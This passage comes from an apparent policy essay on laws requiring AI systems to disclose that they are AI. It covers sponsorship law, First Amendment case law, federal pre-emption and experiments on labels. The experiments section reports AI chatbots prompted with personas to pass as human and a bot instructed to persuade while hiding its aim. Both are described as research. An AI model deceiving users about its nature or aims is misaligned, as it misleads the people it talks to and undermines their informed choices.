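The broadcast rule requires disclosure of any payment for playing a song. The payment has an amount, a date and two parties who know about it, and it can leave records, such as the price sheets in New York's payola cases.

AI involvement has no comparable starting point. Dana's first and last emails came from the same software but differed in how much attention she gave them. Legislators have tried to define the boundary with "substantially all", "limited or no human oversight" and "properly reviewed", but none of these phrases sets a numerical threshold. A rule requiring disclosure of any AI involvement would be as simple as the broadcast rule, but it would require the same notice on a message whose spelling AI had corrected as on one that no human had seen.

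The contrast is easy to exaggerate, because sponsorship law also raises questions of degree. In 1960 Congress had to consider when free records amounted to payment, and its committee answered with examples of how many copies did. The Commission's examples of coding assistants and robotic pets serve the same purpose. AI systems can also leave better records than a cash bribe. A company's software could log when the AI produced each draft, how long Dana had it open and what she changed. Even with a precise account of what happened, an investigator might not know whether the law required a notice.

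Companies may also arrange their work around an uncertain boundary. WHAS's advertiser tried to hide a campaign's money by changing the name of the committee that formally paid. Similarly, a company could try to avoid an AI notice by hiring someone to press "send".

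## Court rulings and arguments on compelling speakers to identify themselves

The First Amendment restricts *compelled speech*, including what a law makes a company tell its customers. Broadcasters get less protection from such laws than newspapers or pamphleteers do, so a disclosure requirement that is constitutional for a radio station could be unconstitutional for a chatbot company.

### Why courts treat broadcasters differently

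In the 1960s a small Pennsylvania radio station aired an attack on the journalist Fred Cook and refused him free time to reply. The FCC ordered the station to give him the time, and the Supreme Court upheld the order in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969). Far more people wanted to broadcast than there were frequencies, so the government had to choose among them. The Court reasoned that the government could therefore require the broadcasters it licensed to serve the members of the public who were kept off the air.

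Five years later, in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo*, the Court struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a similar right of reply in newspapers. The defenders' argument that hardly anyone could afford to start a newspaper did not persuade the Court. A shortage of frequencies justified extra duties on broadcasters because it forced the government to hand out licences, but high costs do not force the government to license newspapers. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Court found no comparable shortage on the internet.

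Chatbot companies are in the same position as newspapers. The chips and electricity behind a leading AI model are scarce and expensive, but no agency has to decide who may run a chatbot. A state could not easily get around this by requiring chatbot licences, because the Court warned in 2018 against letting states reduce a group's speech rights simply by licensing it.

A disclosure rule for AI systems can't rely on the broadcast rationale, but it may not need to. In *Red Lion*, the Court used that rationale to uphold a much heavier duty than a sponsorship announcement, since the station had to carry a critic's own words. Courts have upheld lighter disclosure duties for speakers without a broadcast licence, mainly when they are selling something or trying to influence an election.

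### The tests and the cases behind them

Courts choose among several tests according to what kind of speech a law affects.

| Test | Where courts usually apply it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | Facts a business must state about its own goods or services | A reasonable link to an aim such as preventing deception, and no undue burden |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Other limits on advertising; neutral rules about how people speak | The rule serves a substantial interest without restricting much more speech than it needs to |
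| Exacting scrutiny | Disclosure in elections | A substantial relation to an important interest, and a close fit |
| Strict scrutiny | Most other compelled speech; rules aimed at particular subjects | The least restrictive way of serving a compelling interest |

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but left out that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio discipline him, because a seller has little interest in withholding "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about his terms. *Milavetz v. United States* (2010) is even closer to AI identity disclosure, because it shows that the government can sometimes make a business say what kind of business it is. The Court upheld a law that made bankruptcy lawyers describe themselves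 in advertisements as debt relief agencies, although the lawyers thought the label was confusing.

*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) limited this power. California required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice about free or low-cost state services that included abortion. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice concerned the state's services and a highly controversial subject. The Court also rejected a requirement that unlicensed centres disclose that they were unlicensed, even though this was a plain fact about themselves. California had not shown that anyone was confused, and the notice was so long that a billboard reading "Choose Life" might have needed 29 more words in as many as 13 languages.

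Political speech gets stronger protection. Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax in Ohio, some of them signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", and the state fined her $100 for leaving off her name and address. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court ruled for her, holding that giving voters additional relevant information did not justify making a writer say something she would rather omit.

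Fifteen years after *McIntyre*, in *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Court upheld a requirement that televised election advertisements name whoever was responsible for them. The two rulings are hard to reconcile completely, though McIntyre was a private citizen with a leaflet and the later case involved an organisation buying airtime close to an election.

Who has to disclose also matters. In 2018, Maryland passed a law requiring websites to publish who had bought each political advertisement and how much they had paid, and to keep records for state inspectors. Several newspapers sued, and in *Washington Post v. McManus* (2019) a federal appeals court ruled for them, partly because the duty fell on sites that merely carried the message and could avoid it by refusing political advertisements, as Google had already done in Maryland. The law also suited its purpose poorly. It was a response to Russian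 interference in the 2016 election, but the Russians had relied heavily on unpaid posts, which the law did not cover, and had used social networks, not newspaper sites.

The Supreme Court had upheld similar record-keeping requirements for broadcasters in 2003, so *McManus* shows how much more protection a website can have than a station. The *McManus* ruling covered only the news sites that sued and left open whether Maryland could apply its law to a company like Facebook.

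### Lamo and Calo's case against a blanket bot law

Lamo and Calo think a state could require disclosure from bots that sell things or campaign in elections. They object to laws that would cover every bot, as a bill before the US Senate in 2018 might have done. Their argument has four premises:

1. A law that compels or restricts speech must fit the harm that justifies it.
2. A blanket law fits badly, because it covers harmless bots and leaves some of the harm untouched.
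3. Enforcing it would unmask people who have a right to speak anonymously.
4. It would spoil speech that depends on the audience not knowing whether a bot is speaking.

Premise 1 is settled law, although courts differ on how close the fit must be. The other three are open to dispute.

#### Fit with the harm

Lamo and Calo argue that a blanket law on labelling bots would need a separate justification for each setting, and another for each new use of bots. Consumer protection may justify labelling a sales bot, and honest elections may justify labelling a campaign bot, but neither justifies labelling a bot that posts ideas for stories.

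One reply is that people's interest in knowing what they are talking to applies in every setting. After *McIntyre*, that interest probably isn't enough to justify a disclosure rule outside commerce. *I Smell a Bot*, a law review comment defending California's SB 1001, makes the better argument that a bot label regulates how people communicate, not what they say. The comment compares the label to a rule requiring cable companies to carry local stations, which the Supreme Court judged under intermediate scrutiny. California legislators helped this argument by saying they did not assume bots are less trustworthy than people.

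But Lamo and Calo point out that a law limited to sales and elections does not qualify as a rule about the manner of speech, because such a rule must apply whatever the subject. Legislators who narrow a law this way make it fit its purpose more closely, but they can no longer claim that it is neutral.

Premise 2 also relies on labelled bots still being able to inflate a candidate's following. The labels could help against this harm if platforms left labelled accounts out of follower counts and trending lists. But this would do little about foreign operators who ignore American law, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute.

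#### Unmasking human speakers

Suppose an anonymous account keeps posting odd criticisms of a local politician, who reports it as an unlabelled bot. To investigate, the prosecutor has to look for whoever runs the account. If a person is writing the posts herself, she may have to give up her anonymity to prove that she broke no law.

An early draft of SB 1001 would have made this worse. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, platforms would have had 72 hours after a report to decide whether to label or remove the account. Under that pressure, a platform would have had little reason to defend its users, and people could have filed false reports to silence opponents. The legislature dropped the provision.

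*I Smell a Bot* replies that the disclosure reveals nothing about the operator, because it "only requires the puppet to acknowledge its strings". That is true of a bot that complies, but it does not help a human wrongly accused of being a bot. Lamo and Calo suggest that a platform or another trusted party could certify that an account's owner is human without naming them. They doubt that a prosecutor would have to accept the certificate, but a legislature could require it.

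Legislators could also borrow a procedure that many courts use before unmasking an anonymous defendant in a defamation case. These courts require the plaintiff to notify the speaker and produce evidence for every part of the claim, and they then weigh the harm to each side.

Technical progress since 2019 has strengthened this premise. Lamo and Calo thought that an accused person could usually prove she was human by holding a conversation, but conversation is now a weak test. The premise barely applies to a company's own chatbot, however, because a telephone company's customers, for example, know which company they have contacted, and an investigator can ask it for records without exposing an anonymous critic.

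#### Lost forms of expression

Some artists run accounts that leave readers unsure whether a person or a program is writing. Lamo and Calo mention @MagicRealismBot, which posts storylines in the style of magical realism. A label would remove that uncertainty, and the artist could not make the same work in another way. The Knight First Amendment Institute adds that many platforms ban bots, so an account labeled as a bot may be removed. A loosely written law could also cover people with disabilities who post through voice-to-text software.

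Legislators can answer most of this with exemptions and careful definitions, like SB 1001's intent test and its narrow definition of a bot. With an exemption for art, someone would still have to decide what counts as art, which is awkward when a parody is also political. But a business gains nothing from this premise, because a seller's wish to be mistaken for a person is not an artistic purpose, and Lamo and Calo concede that disclosure is unlikely to detract from a commercial message.

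They also worry that labels would make all bot speech easy to sort, so that platforms or foreign governments could block it as a category. The same sorting would let platforms discount fake followers. Whether it does more good than harm depends on who uses it. American courts would probably not treat a private platform's choice to block bots as a First Amendment violation.

### Rulings on AI labels and chatbot speech

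*Kohls v. Bonta* is the most direct ruling on AI labels. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a parody campaign advertisement that used an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. California then restricted deceptive AI content about elections and allowed parody only if it carried a label. The label's letters had to be at least as large as any others in the video, so in Kohls's video the label would have filled the screen.

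In October 2024, a federal judge, John Mendez, blocked all of the law except its requirement of a spoken notice for audio recordings, which he found less burdensome. He struck the law down in August 2025. He also struck down a related law on platforms because it conflicted with the federal statute that protects them from liability for users' posts.

The California law dealt with false depictions of candidates, so the ruling doesn't decide whether a chatbot must identify itself. But it suggests that courts will look closely at the size of a label, and that an exemption does little to protect parody if the label spoils the humor.

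In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, after her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to one of its characters, killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's replies. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to dismiss the case on that ground, saying she was not prepared at that stage to treat the output as speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her ruling.

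*Garcia* gives only limited support for requiring chatbot labels, because a notice that the state requires is still something the company must say, even if the chatbot's replies are not speech. The ruling is more helpful to a state that regulates what a chatbot does, for example by forbidding it to encourage self-harm.

Companies' recent compelled-speech lawsuits have focused on social media. On 13 November 2026, NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, sued New York over a law requiring platforms to show mental health warnings. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) presents the warnings as messages written by the state. A court has already blocked a similar measure in Colorado, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*. NetChoice is also challenging Minnesota's version, on the ground that social media's effect on mental health is a "highly controversial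 topic" (MediaPost, *NetChoice Presses Court To Block Minnesota Warning Label Law*, 2026).

If anyone has brought a similar challenge to the AI notice in a companion chatbot law, it has attracted much less attention. "You are talking to an AI" would be easier to defend than a mental health warning, because it states a fact about the product that the company knows to be true. A companion law that also required the chatbot to warn users about loneliness or addiction would be easier to challenge.

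### Three rules under these tests

**Sales chatbots.** If a state required a company's chatbot to say at the start of a sales conversation that it is an AI, *Zauderer* should apply, because the notice is short, factual and about the company's own service. Under *NIFLA*, the state would need evidence that customers are actually confused. Marketing such as EliseAI's boast that visitors asked to meet "Elise" would help provide it.

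The company might reply that *Zauderer* covers advertisements, not conversations. Even under intermediate scrutiny, the state would have a good case, because it is hard to think of a less burdensome way to tell customers what they are dealing with. This rule would probably survive, though a long warning repeated with every message might not.

A law requiring every automated social media account to carry a label would cover poems, jokes and political commentary as well as sales, so *Zauderer* could not support all of it. The state would have to persuade a court that the label is a neutral rule about the manner of speech, then show that it fits a substantial interest across all those uses. The state could draw on *I Smell a Bot*'s analogy with cable television, but the artists' accounts are a strong counterexample. A court would probably strike the law down or at least refuse to apply it to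 art and commentary.

**Political bots.** The outcome is least certain for a rule requiring bots to identify themselves when they urge people to vote for a candidate. *Citizens United* supports disclosure in elections, and saying "I am automated" reveals less than the name and address that Ohio demanded from McIntyre. *I Smell a Bot* makes a similar case and predicts that a court would uphold SB 1001 under a more lenient test than strict scrutiny. It concedes that California could have trouble defending the law under strict scrutiny, partly because it is unclear whether labels would stop bots from influencing people.

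*I Smell a Bot* has a weaker answer to *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), in which the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina law on charity fundraising. The paper describes the law as requiring donors' names, but the law required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors what share of past donations had reached the charity. A better answer is in a footnote to the Court's opinion, which would allow a state to make fundraisers disclose that they are professionals. Like an AI identity disclosure, this disclosure tells listeners what kind of speaker they are dealing with.

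A rule requiring campaigns and other organised operators to put a small label on their own bots has a reasonable chance of being upheld. Requiring news sites to find and label other people's bots would conflict with *McManus*, and requiring an oversized label on satire would conflict with *Kohls*. The rule would also need to protect real people whom rival campaigns accuse of being bots.

The disclosure in *Citizens United* identified the principal behind an advertisement, and the Court valued it because voters can use a sponsor's name to judge the advertisement. A state defending an AI notice would also have to explain how voters can use the knowledge that a message is automated.

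### Federal attempts to override state laws

Federal law can override, or *pre-empt*, even a state law that satisfies the First Amendment. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. President Trump then tried to act without Congress through an executive order on 11 December 2025 (Federal Register, 2025).

The order told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days, including any that might make companies disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. It also set up a group of government lawyers to challenge state laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with laws on the list.

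Within 90 days of Commerce publishing its list, the FCC was to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a national "reporting and disclosure standard for AI models" that would override conflicting state laws. Brendan Carr, the FCC chairman, said the commission would open the proceeding and was "open-minded on where that goes", according to FedScoop. The order didn't specify whether the standard should cover notices to chatbot users. The phrase "AI models" suggests reports about the models themselves, such as their safety tests.

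The FCC's authority for such a standard looks weak. It had already asked about overriding state AI rules in an inquiry into obstacles to building communication networks. Twenty-three attorneys general replied that none of their states' AI laws was "remotely related" to limiting the operation of those networks, according to Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption*. Public Knowledge's *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?* argues that Congress's power over interstate commerce does not displace state law until Congress uses it. The FCC lost its 2022 case over foreign sponsors because it had added one search requirement to a detailed disclosure statute, and it has no such statute for chatbots.

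The order also directed the FTC to explain when federal law against deception overrides state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs". The agency proposed its statement in July 2026, about four months after the deadline. PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026) reports that the agency warned developers they could break federal law if they changed a model's output to satisfy a state without telling users. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that the agency's main example was a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination that the state had already repealed. This theory hardly threatens identity notices, since telling a customer that a chatbot is an AI makes its output more truthful.

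Congress could override state laws that require AI systems to identify themselves. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", in the words of Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Most state identification laws regulate how businesses use chatbots, so they would probably fall outside that description. The bill would be more likely to block a state law that required developers to build the disclosure into the model.

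State laws were still in force at the start of December 2026, and Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law. At a debate in Washington on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, complained that states might define AI products differently and called for one national standard. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) also saw a role for Congress but wanted federal law to match the strongest state protections, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

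The November elections made broad pre-emption less likely. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats from January. *Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026) describes the result as upending Republican plans for pre-emption. Trahan's part in the June draft shows that some Democrats would still accept limited pre-emption. Laws protecting children are the safest, because even Trump's order told officials not to propose overriding them. That would help the companion chatbot laws where they cover minors, but not necessarily the notices they require for adults.

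## Experiments on telling people that they are dealing with an AI

An AI notice can correct a belief only if people are wrong about what they are dealing with. In recent tests, the share of people who mistook an AI for a person ranged from almost none to a clear majority, depending on the setting.

### How often people mistake an AI for a person

The highest rates of mistaking an AI for a person come from the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine at the same time and then says which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran 1,023 five-minute games with 284 students and online workers. When they told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who used slang, interrogators picked it over the real human 73 percent of the time. Without the persona, but still with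 instructions to pass as human, it was picked 36 percent of the time. In fifteen-minute games, interrogators picked the newer GPT-5, using the same persona, 59 percent of the time. Interrogators who knew a lot about language models or often used chatbots did no better than the rest.

A persona takes only a few lines of instructions, so a company that wants its assistant to pass for a person can probably manage it. Customers may be easier to fool than these interrogators, who knew that one of the two was a machine and were trying to spot it. But many customers now assume that a chat window on a company's website is automated.

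Results from other tests are mixed. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a stranger, either a person or a bot. Players matched with a bot recognised it 60 percent of the time. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people shown real and AI-written group discussions picked out the real one 61 percent of the time.

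Voices are no easier to identify as human or AI. Listeners in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) classified only 37.5 percent of scam-call recordings correctly, which is worse than guessing, while judges in *Human or Machine?* (2026) classified about 73 percent of spoken dialogues correctly.

People still seem able to tell when they are on a video call with an AI. Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026), in *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, put 200 people on a call with an AI avatar without telling them what it was. Afterwards 80.5 percent said they had realised within ten seconds, and only 1 percent said they never had. These figures probably overstate how well participants detected the AI, because the researchers asked how long it took them to realise, which revealed that they had been talking to one. The avatars also paused for nearly four seconds on average before replying, a delay that better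 software will shorten.

An AI can also pass for a particular person. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system from ten years of one researcher's messages and had it imitate the researcher in chats with friends and colleagues. The friends took it for the researcher in 7 of 20 rounds against the real researcher, and preferred it in 7 of 10 rounds against a human friend imitating the researcher. There were too few rounds to rule out chance, but the buyer on Facebook Marketplace made the same kind of mistake in thinking Meta's agent was the seller.

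### An AI notice compared with an intent notice

In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, by contrast, nearly everyone knew they were talking to an AI. They ran it in the last week of July 2026, just before the EU's chatbot rule took effect. Each of the 1,500 British participants rated one of 60 policies on a 100-point scale, chatted with a bot that argued for it, and then rated it again. The bot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and had instructions to use facts and evidence without revealing that it was trying to persuade. The survey described the chat as outreach from a campaign.

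One group saw no notice. A second group saw a card with the EU's badge for AI-generated content, could not dismiss the card for ten seconds, and then saw a banner throughout the chat. For the third group, the card and banner also said that the bot had instructions to change participants' opinions. This group's card named the position the bot would argue for, quoted its instructions and disclosed that one of them was to hide its aim. The bot's server had no information about which group a participant was in, so the bot could not adjust its approach.

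| | No notice | AI notice | AI notice with aim and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 509 | 494 | 497 |
| Average shift towards the bot's position (points) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Said afterwards that they had talked with an AI | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Openly disagreed with the bot during the chat | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |
| Felt deceived (scale of 1 to 7) | 1.78 | 1.74 | 2.02 |

The AI notice on its own made no measurable difference. In the raw averages, it appeared to raise persuasion by half a point, but the people who saw it happened to start about 1.7 points less favourable to their policy, which left them more room to move. After adjusting for starting attitudes, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr put the difference at 0.06 points.

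A small or noisy experiment can easily miss a real effect, so a result near zero doesn't show that a notice has none. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore used an *equivalence test*. Before collecting any data, they chose a margin of 3.7 points, or about 0.15 standard deviations. They then tested the claim that the notice reduced persuasion by at least that much and the claim that it increased persuasion by at least that much. They rejected both at the 5 percent level, which leaves only effects smaller than the margin.

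The 90 percent confidence interval supports the same conclusion, since it ran from −1.97 to 2.08, entirely inside the margin. The margin is wide, at more than a quarter of the bot's effect, but the interval suggests that any reduction was below two points, or about a sixth of the effect.

The likely explanation is that the notice told people nothing new. In the group without one, 98 percent said they had talked with an AI chatbot, and nearly 30 percent even remembered seeing an AI label that was never there. At most 2 percent of people could have learned anything from the notice. Even if it had made every one of them ignore the bot completely, the average shift would have fallen by only about a quarter of a point:

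0.02 × 12.6 ≈ 0.25

The experiment is therefore good evidence that reminding people they are talking to an AI does not make the AI less persuasive. It provides very little evidence about how people react when they discover that a supposed person is a machine.

Adding the aim and instructions to the notice cut the shift by 6.8 points, or about half, and the estimated shift was smaller for all 60 policies. People who saw the fuller notice stayed engaged. They wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice, and twice as many of them openly disagreed with the bot. They also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. About 79 percent of them later recalled the fuller notice. If the notice affected only those who recalled it, it lowered the shift among them by about 8.6 points.

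The fuller notice combined several elements, so the experiment can't show which of them worked. The instruction to hide the aim may have mattered a lot, and a company that had to publish its instructions would presumably delete that one first. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also chose policies on which earlier participants had been easy to persuade, and tested only one model with one fact-heavy style. Participants had to stay for at least two rounds, whereas the target of a real campaign could close the window as soon as the notice appeared. A company could also state a false aim, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such notices to be binding and open to audit.

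### Other warnings about an AI's aims

An AI can still persuade people who have been warned that it will try to change their minds. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, had Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory discuss it with an AI that argued against it. Belief fell by 10.9 points out of 100 after the standard introduction, and by 9.1 points when the researchers gave this warning beforehand. Only 132 people got the warning, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest reduction in the effect. Still, Costello and colleagues estimated a probability of at least 97 percent that the warning left at least half of the effect intact.

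Their warning was milder than the British one because it did not quote instructions or reveal a plan to hide the aim. The AI's evidence may also have mattered more to people than its motives. When Costello and colleagues told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. Halving the length of its replies, or presenting the chat as a debate, did not detectably weaken the effect.

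Telling people that an AI is politically biased against their side can also make it less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held a belief that most academic economists reject, for example about the benefits of rent control. Before ChatGPT tried to talk them out of it, some participants read that its training data leaned towards sources favouring the party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning added a photograph of Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, with a politician from that party.

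This warning reduced the correction by 28 percent. Participants who saw it wrote and argued more, much like the British participants who saw the bot's instructions. The warning was about which side ChatGPT favored, not whether it was an AI, so it is closer to naming a sponsor than to an AI identity disclosure. Because ChatGPT was defending the view that most economists hold, the warning also left people with more of their mistakes.

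### When people might believe the author is human

To test whether learning that an AI is speaking changes people's minds, researchers need participants who would otherwise be unsure or wrong about who is speaking. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) came closer, using short written arguments. In 2024, the researchers showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They said the author was an expert AI model, said it was a human policy expert, or didn't mention an author.

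Among people who saw no label, 31 percent thought an AI had written the message, 39 percent thought a human had, and the rest were unsure. Among people who saw the AI label, 94.6 percent believed it. The label therefore changed or settled most readers' beliefs about the author, but it had no visible effect on their opinions. The messages moved support by 9.7 points on average, and the AI label changed that by 0.1 points compared with no label (95 percent confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0).

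Compared with the British result, this is stronger evidence that an AI notice can inform people without making them harder to persuade. However, the label read "expert AI model". The word "expert" may have offset any distrust of AI, and no legislature would require it. Gallegos and colleagues also found that older people were about 3 points less persuaded by the AI label than by the human one, so the average may hide an effect on some people.

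Two experiments on conversations reached opposite conclusions. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". Both groups talked to the same model, which argued against a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief. The conversations weakened the beliefs by about the same amount in both groups.

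The deception only partly worked. In comments at the end, 45 percent of the "expert" group clearly described a human, 21 percent suspected an AI, and the others wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI didn't change the result. The "expert" group also had a higher dropout rate (47.5 percent against 42.7 percent), but counting dropouts as unpersuaded didn't change the result either.

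In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) used a similar design with 554 British and American participants who had negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine. The researchers expected people to be more open with a machine because it can't look down on them. Instead, belief in a COVID-19 conspiracy theory fell by 7 points when people knew they were talking to an AI and by nearly 13 when they thought they were talking to a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Participants rated the supposed human as more neutral, which seemed to explain much of the gap.

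Ballot and colleagues removed 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, so the remaining participants may have been more trusting. With those 87 included, the human label would still have been more effective, but by less. Its lead would have been about 4 points if they had moved as much as the people who knew it was an AI, and under 2 points if they had not moved at all. The chatbot also wrote in a deliberately human style in both groups, which could have seemed odd coming from an acknowledged AI.

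Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have become warier of AI, and that the source matters more to them when their own health is involved. Either would explain why their result conflicts with that of Boissin and colleagues, as would the difference in participants. If the result holds up, a company or campaign whose chatbot can pass as human has a good deal to gain from not disclosing that it is an AI. In this case, though, disclosure would have helped false beliefs about a vaccine persist.

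*Labeling AI-generated media online* describes two experiments in which labels on posts with AI-made images reduced belief in what the image implied, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A photograph of a flooded street is evidence of a flood only if somebody took it, so learning that an AI made it removes the reason to believe it, whereas a reader can check an argument without knowing who wrote it. A chatbot's claim to have lived in the building it is renting out would also lose its value once the reader learned that it came from an AI.

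### Trust in people who admit to using AI

A notice might affect trust as well as persuasion. In 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, people who disclosed that they had used AI lost some of their audience's trust. According to *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026), Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss to a feeling that the work was less legitimate. *LLM or Human?* (2026) notes that the loss was smaller among people with positive views of AI.

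Studies of news have found something similar. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) cites a study in which readers trusted articles less when they were labeled as AI-generated, even though they rated the same articles as accurate and fair. Listing the article's sources reduced the loss of trust. In advertising, disclosure has both raised and lowered trust.

Disclosure can also help when people are already suspicious. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes a study of summaries of research papers in which readers speculated about whether an AI had written the text when there was no notice. A notice settled the question and made them trust the text more. One possible explanation for all these results is that disclosing AI use lowers trust when the audience had assumed a human did the work, but raises it when they had already guessed.

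These studies mostly concern a person's or publisher's use of AI, which is closer to Dana's AI-drafted emails than to a customer service bot. They also measure trust, which is a poor predictor of influence. In the study by Gallegos and colleagues, readers were just as persuaded by a message when they knew an AI had written it. But the loss of trust gives honest companies a reason not to disclose their use of AI when their competitors don't. A compulsory notice would reduce the disadvantage of disclosing by making competitors disclose too.

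### What happens to messages without a label

Labels may also change how people see anything unlabelled. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* describes earlier research on fact-checking, which found that when a platform marks only some false stories as false, readers find the unmarked ones more believable. An AI label could similarly make unlabelled bots seem more human, though the fact-checking research did not test this.

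The inference that an unlabelled account is human becomes less reliable as fewer bots carry labels. Suppose a social network has 100 human accounts and 100 bots, and 80 of the bots are labelled. The 120 unlabelled accounts include 20 bots, so an unlabelled account is a bot one time in six. Users would be right to trust these accounts more than they would without any labelling, when an account is as likely to be a bot as a human. But anyone who assumes that every unlabelled account is human will be wrong about those 20, whose owners may well have the most to hide. If only 20 bots are labelled, 80 of the 180 unlabelled accounts are bots (44 percent), so a missing label is only weak evidence that an account is human.

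The second case looks more like sponsorship labeling on social media, where most undisclosed advertisements had no label at all. A chatbot rule may work better on large companies' own websites, where regulators can check compliance, than on a social network full of anonymous accounts.

Labels can also mislead people about the labelled content. The same research on headlines found that readers were sceptical of headlines labelled as AI-generated, even true or human-written ones, because they assumed that an AI had done everything. A customer who sees "AI-generated" on an email that Dana checked carefully could make the same mistake.

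Rauchfleisch and Jungherr share the European Commission's worry that people get used to notices. They raise it about their own intent notice, which each participant saw in only one conversation. The notice might have less effect by the time someone encounters a tenth campaign bot, or people might learn to avoid such bots altogether. Experiments that last a few minutes can't show which would happen. Researchers would have to follow the same users for weeks and compare their first reactions with later ones.

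### Reminding lonely people that a chatbot is not human

Laws on companion chatbots rely heavily on repeated reminders that the user is not talking to a person. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and media, argued in an opinion paper in February 2026 that these reminders could do harm. Many users already know that their companion is not a person. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises the concern that constant reminders could worsen the distress of isolated people. Someone who turned to a chatbot because no one else was available would be reminded of that several times a day.

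Campos-Castillo also fears that a reminder could make a vulnerable user want to join the chatbot in its own reality. In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*, Campos-Castillo says that a young person who died by suicide expressed this wish in their last message. WUWM (2026), a Milwaukee radio station, reports a less obvious risk, that people may confide more in a chatbot once they remember that no human is listening, although these conversations lack the legal protection of those with a doctor or lawyer.

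The argument is plausible, but it comes from an opinion paper, not a trial of reminders. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think the harm depends on what the user is talking about, and they do not oppose all reminders. Michigan State University (2026) reports that the two want research on how reminders should be worded and how they affect emotional dependence.

One reply is that forgetting that a chatbot is an AI can also be dangerous. *Tool or Companion?* argues that warm, apparently empathetic responses lead people to treat a chatbot as a social being, which puts vulnerable users at risk of dependence and self-harm. On that view, a reminder interrupts a false impression that the company's design choices created.

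Another reply is that the companionship may not be worth protecting. Fortune (2026) describes a study in which first-year students who texted every day with a chatbot built to act like an ideal friend became no less lonely, while students paired with a random human peer became less lonely. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a 12-month study of adults in four countries, in which loneliness led people to chatbots and using them may then have made it worse. If so, a user who stops using a chatbot after a reminder may lose little. But neither study tested reminders, and a badly timed one can still hurt a person who gains little from a chatbot overall.

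The disagreement affects when users should be reminded that they are talking to an AI. The European Commission's guidelines list conversations with people in distress among those that may need periodic reminders, but Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders are most likely to hurt people in those conversations. New York's three-hour timer applies regardless of the conversation. A more cautious rule could require a clear notice at the start and a truthful answer whenever the user asks, but let the operator postpone a scheduled reminder during a crisis and direct the user to human help. Nobody yet knows whether that would be safer. Researchers could test it by randomly varying the timing and wording of reminders and tracking users' distress, loneliness and hours of use over several months.

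### Designing a test of a notice rule

To test what would happen if a state made leasing chatbots identify themselves, researchers could ask people looking for an apartment to message a leasing office about one. An AI with a human name would reply. The researchers would randomly assign each person to see no notice, the notice "I am an AI system", or that notice plus a statement that the AI acts for the landlord and is meant to get them to sign a lease.

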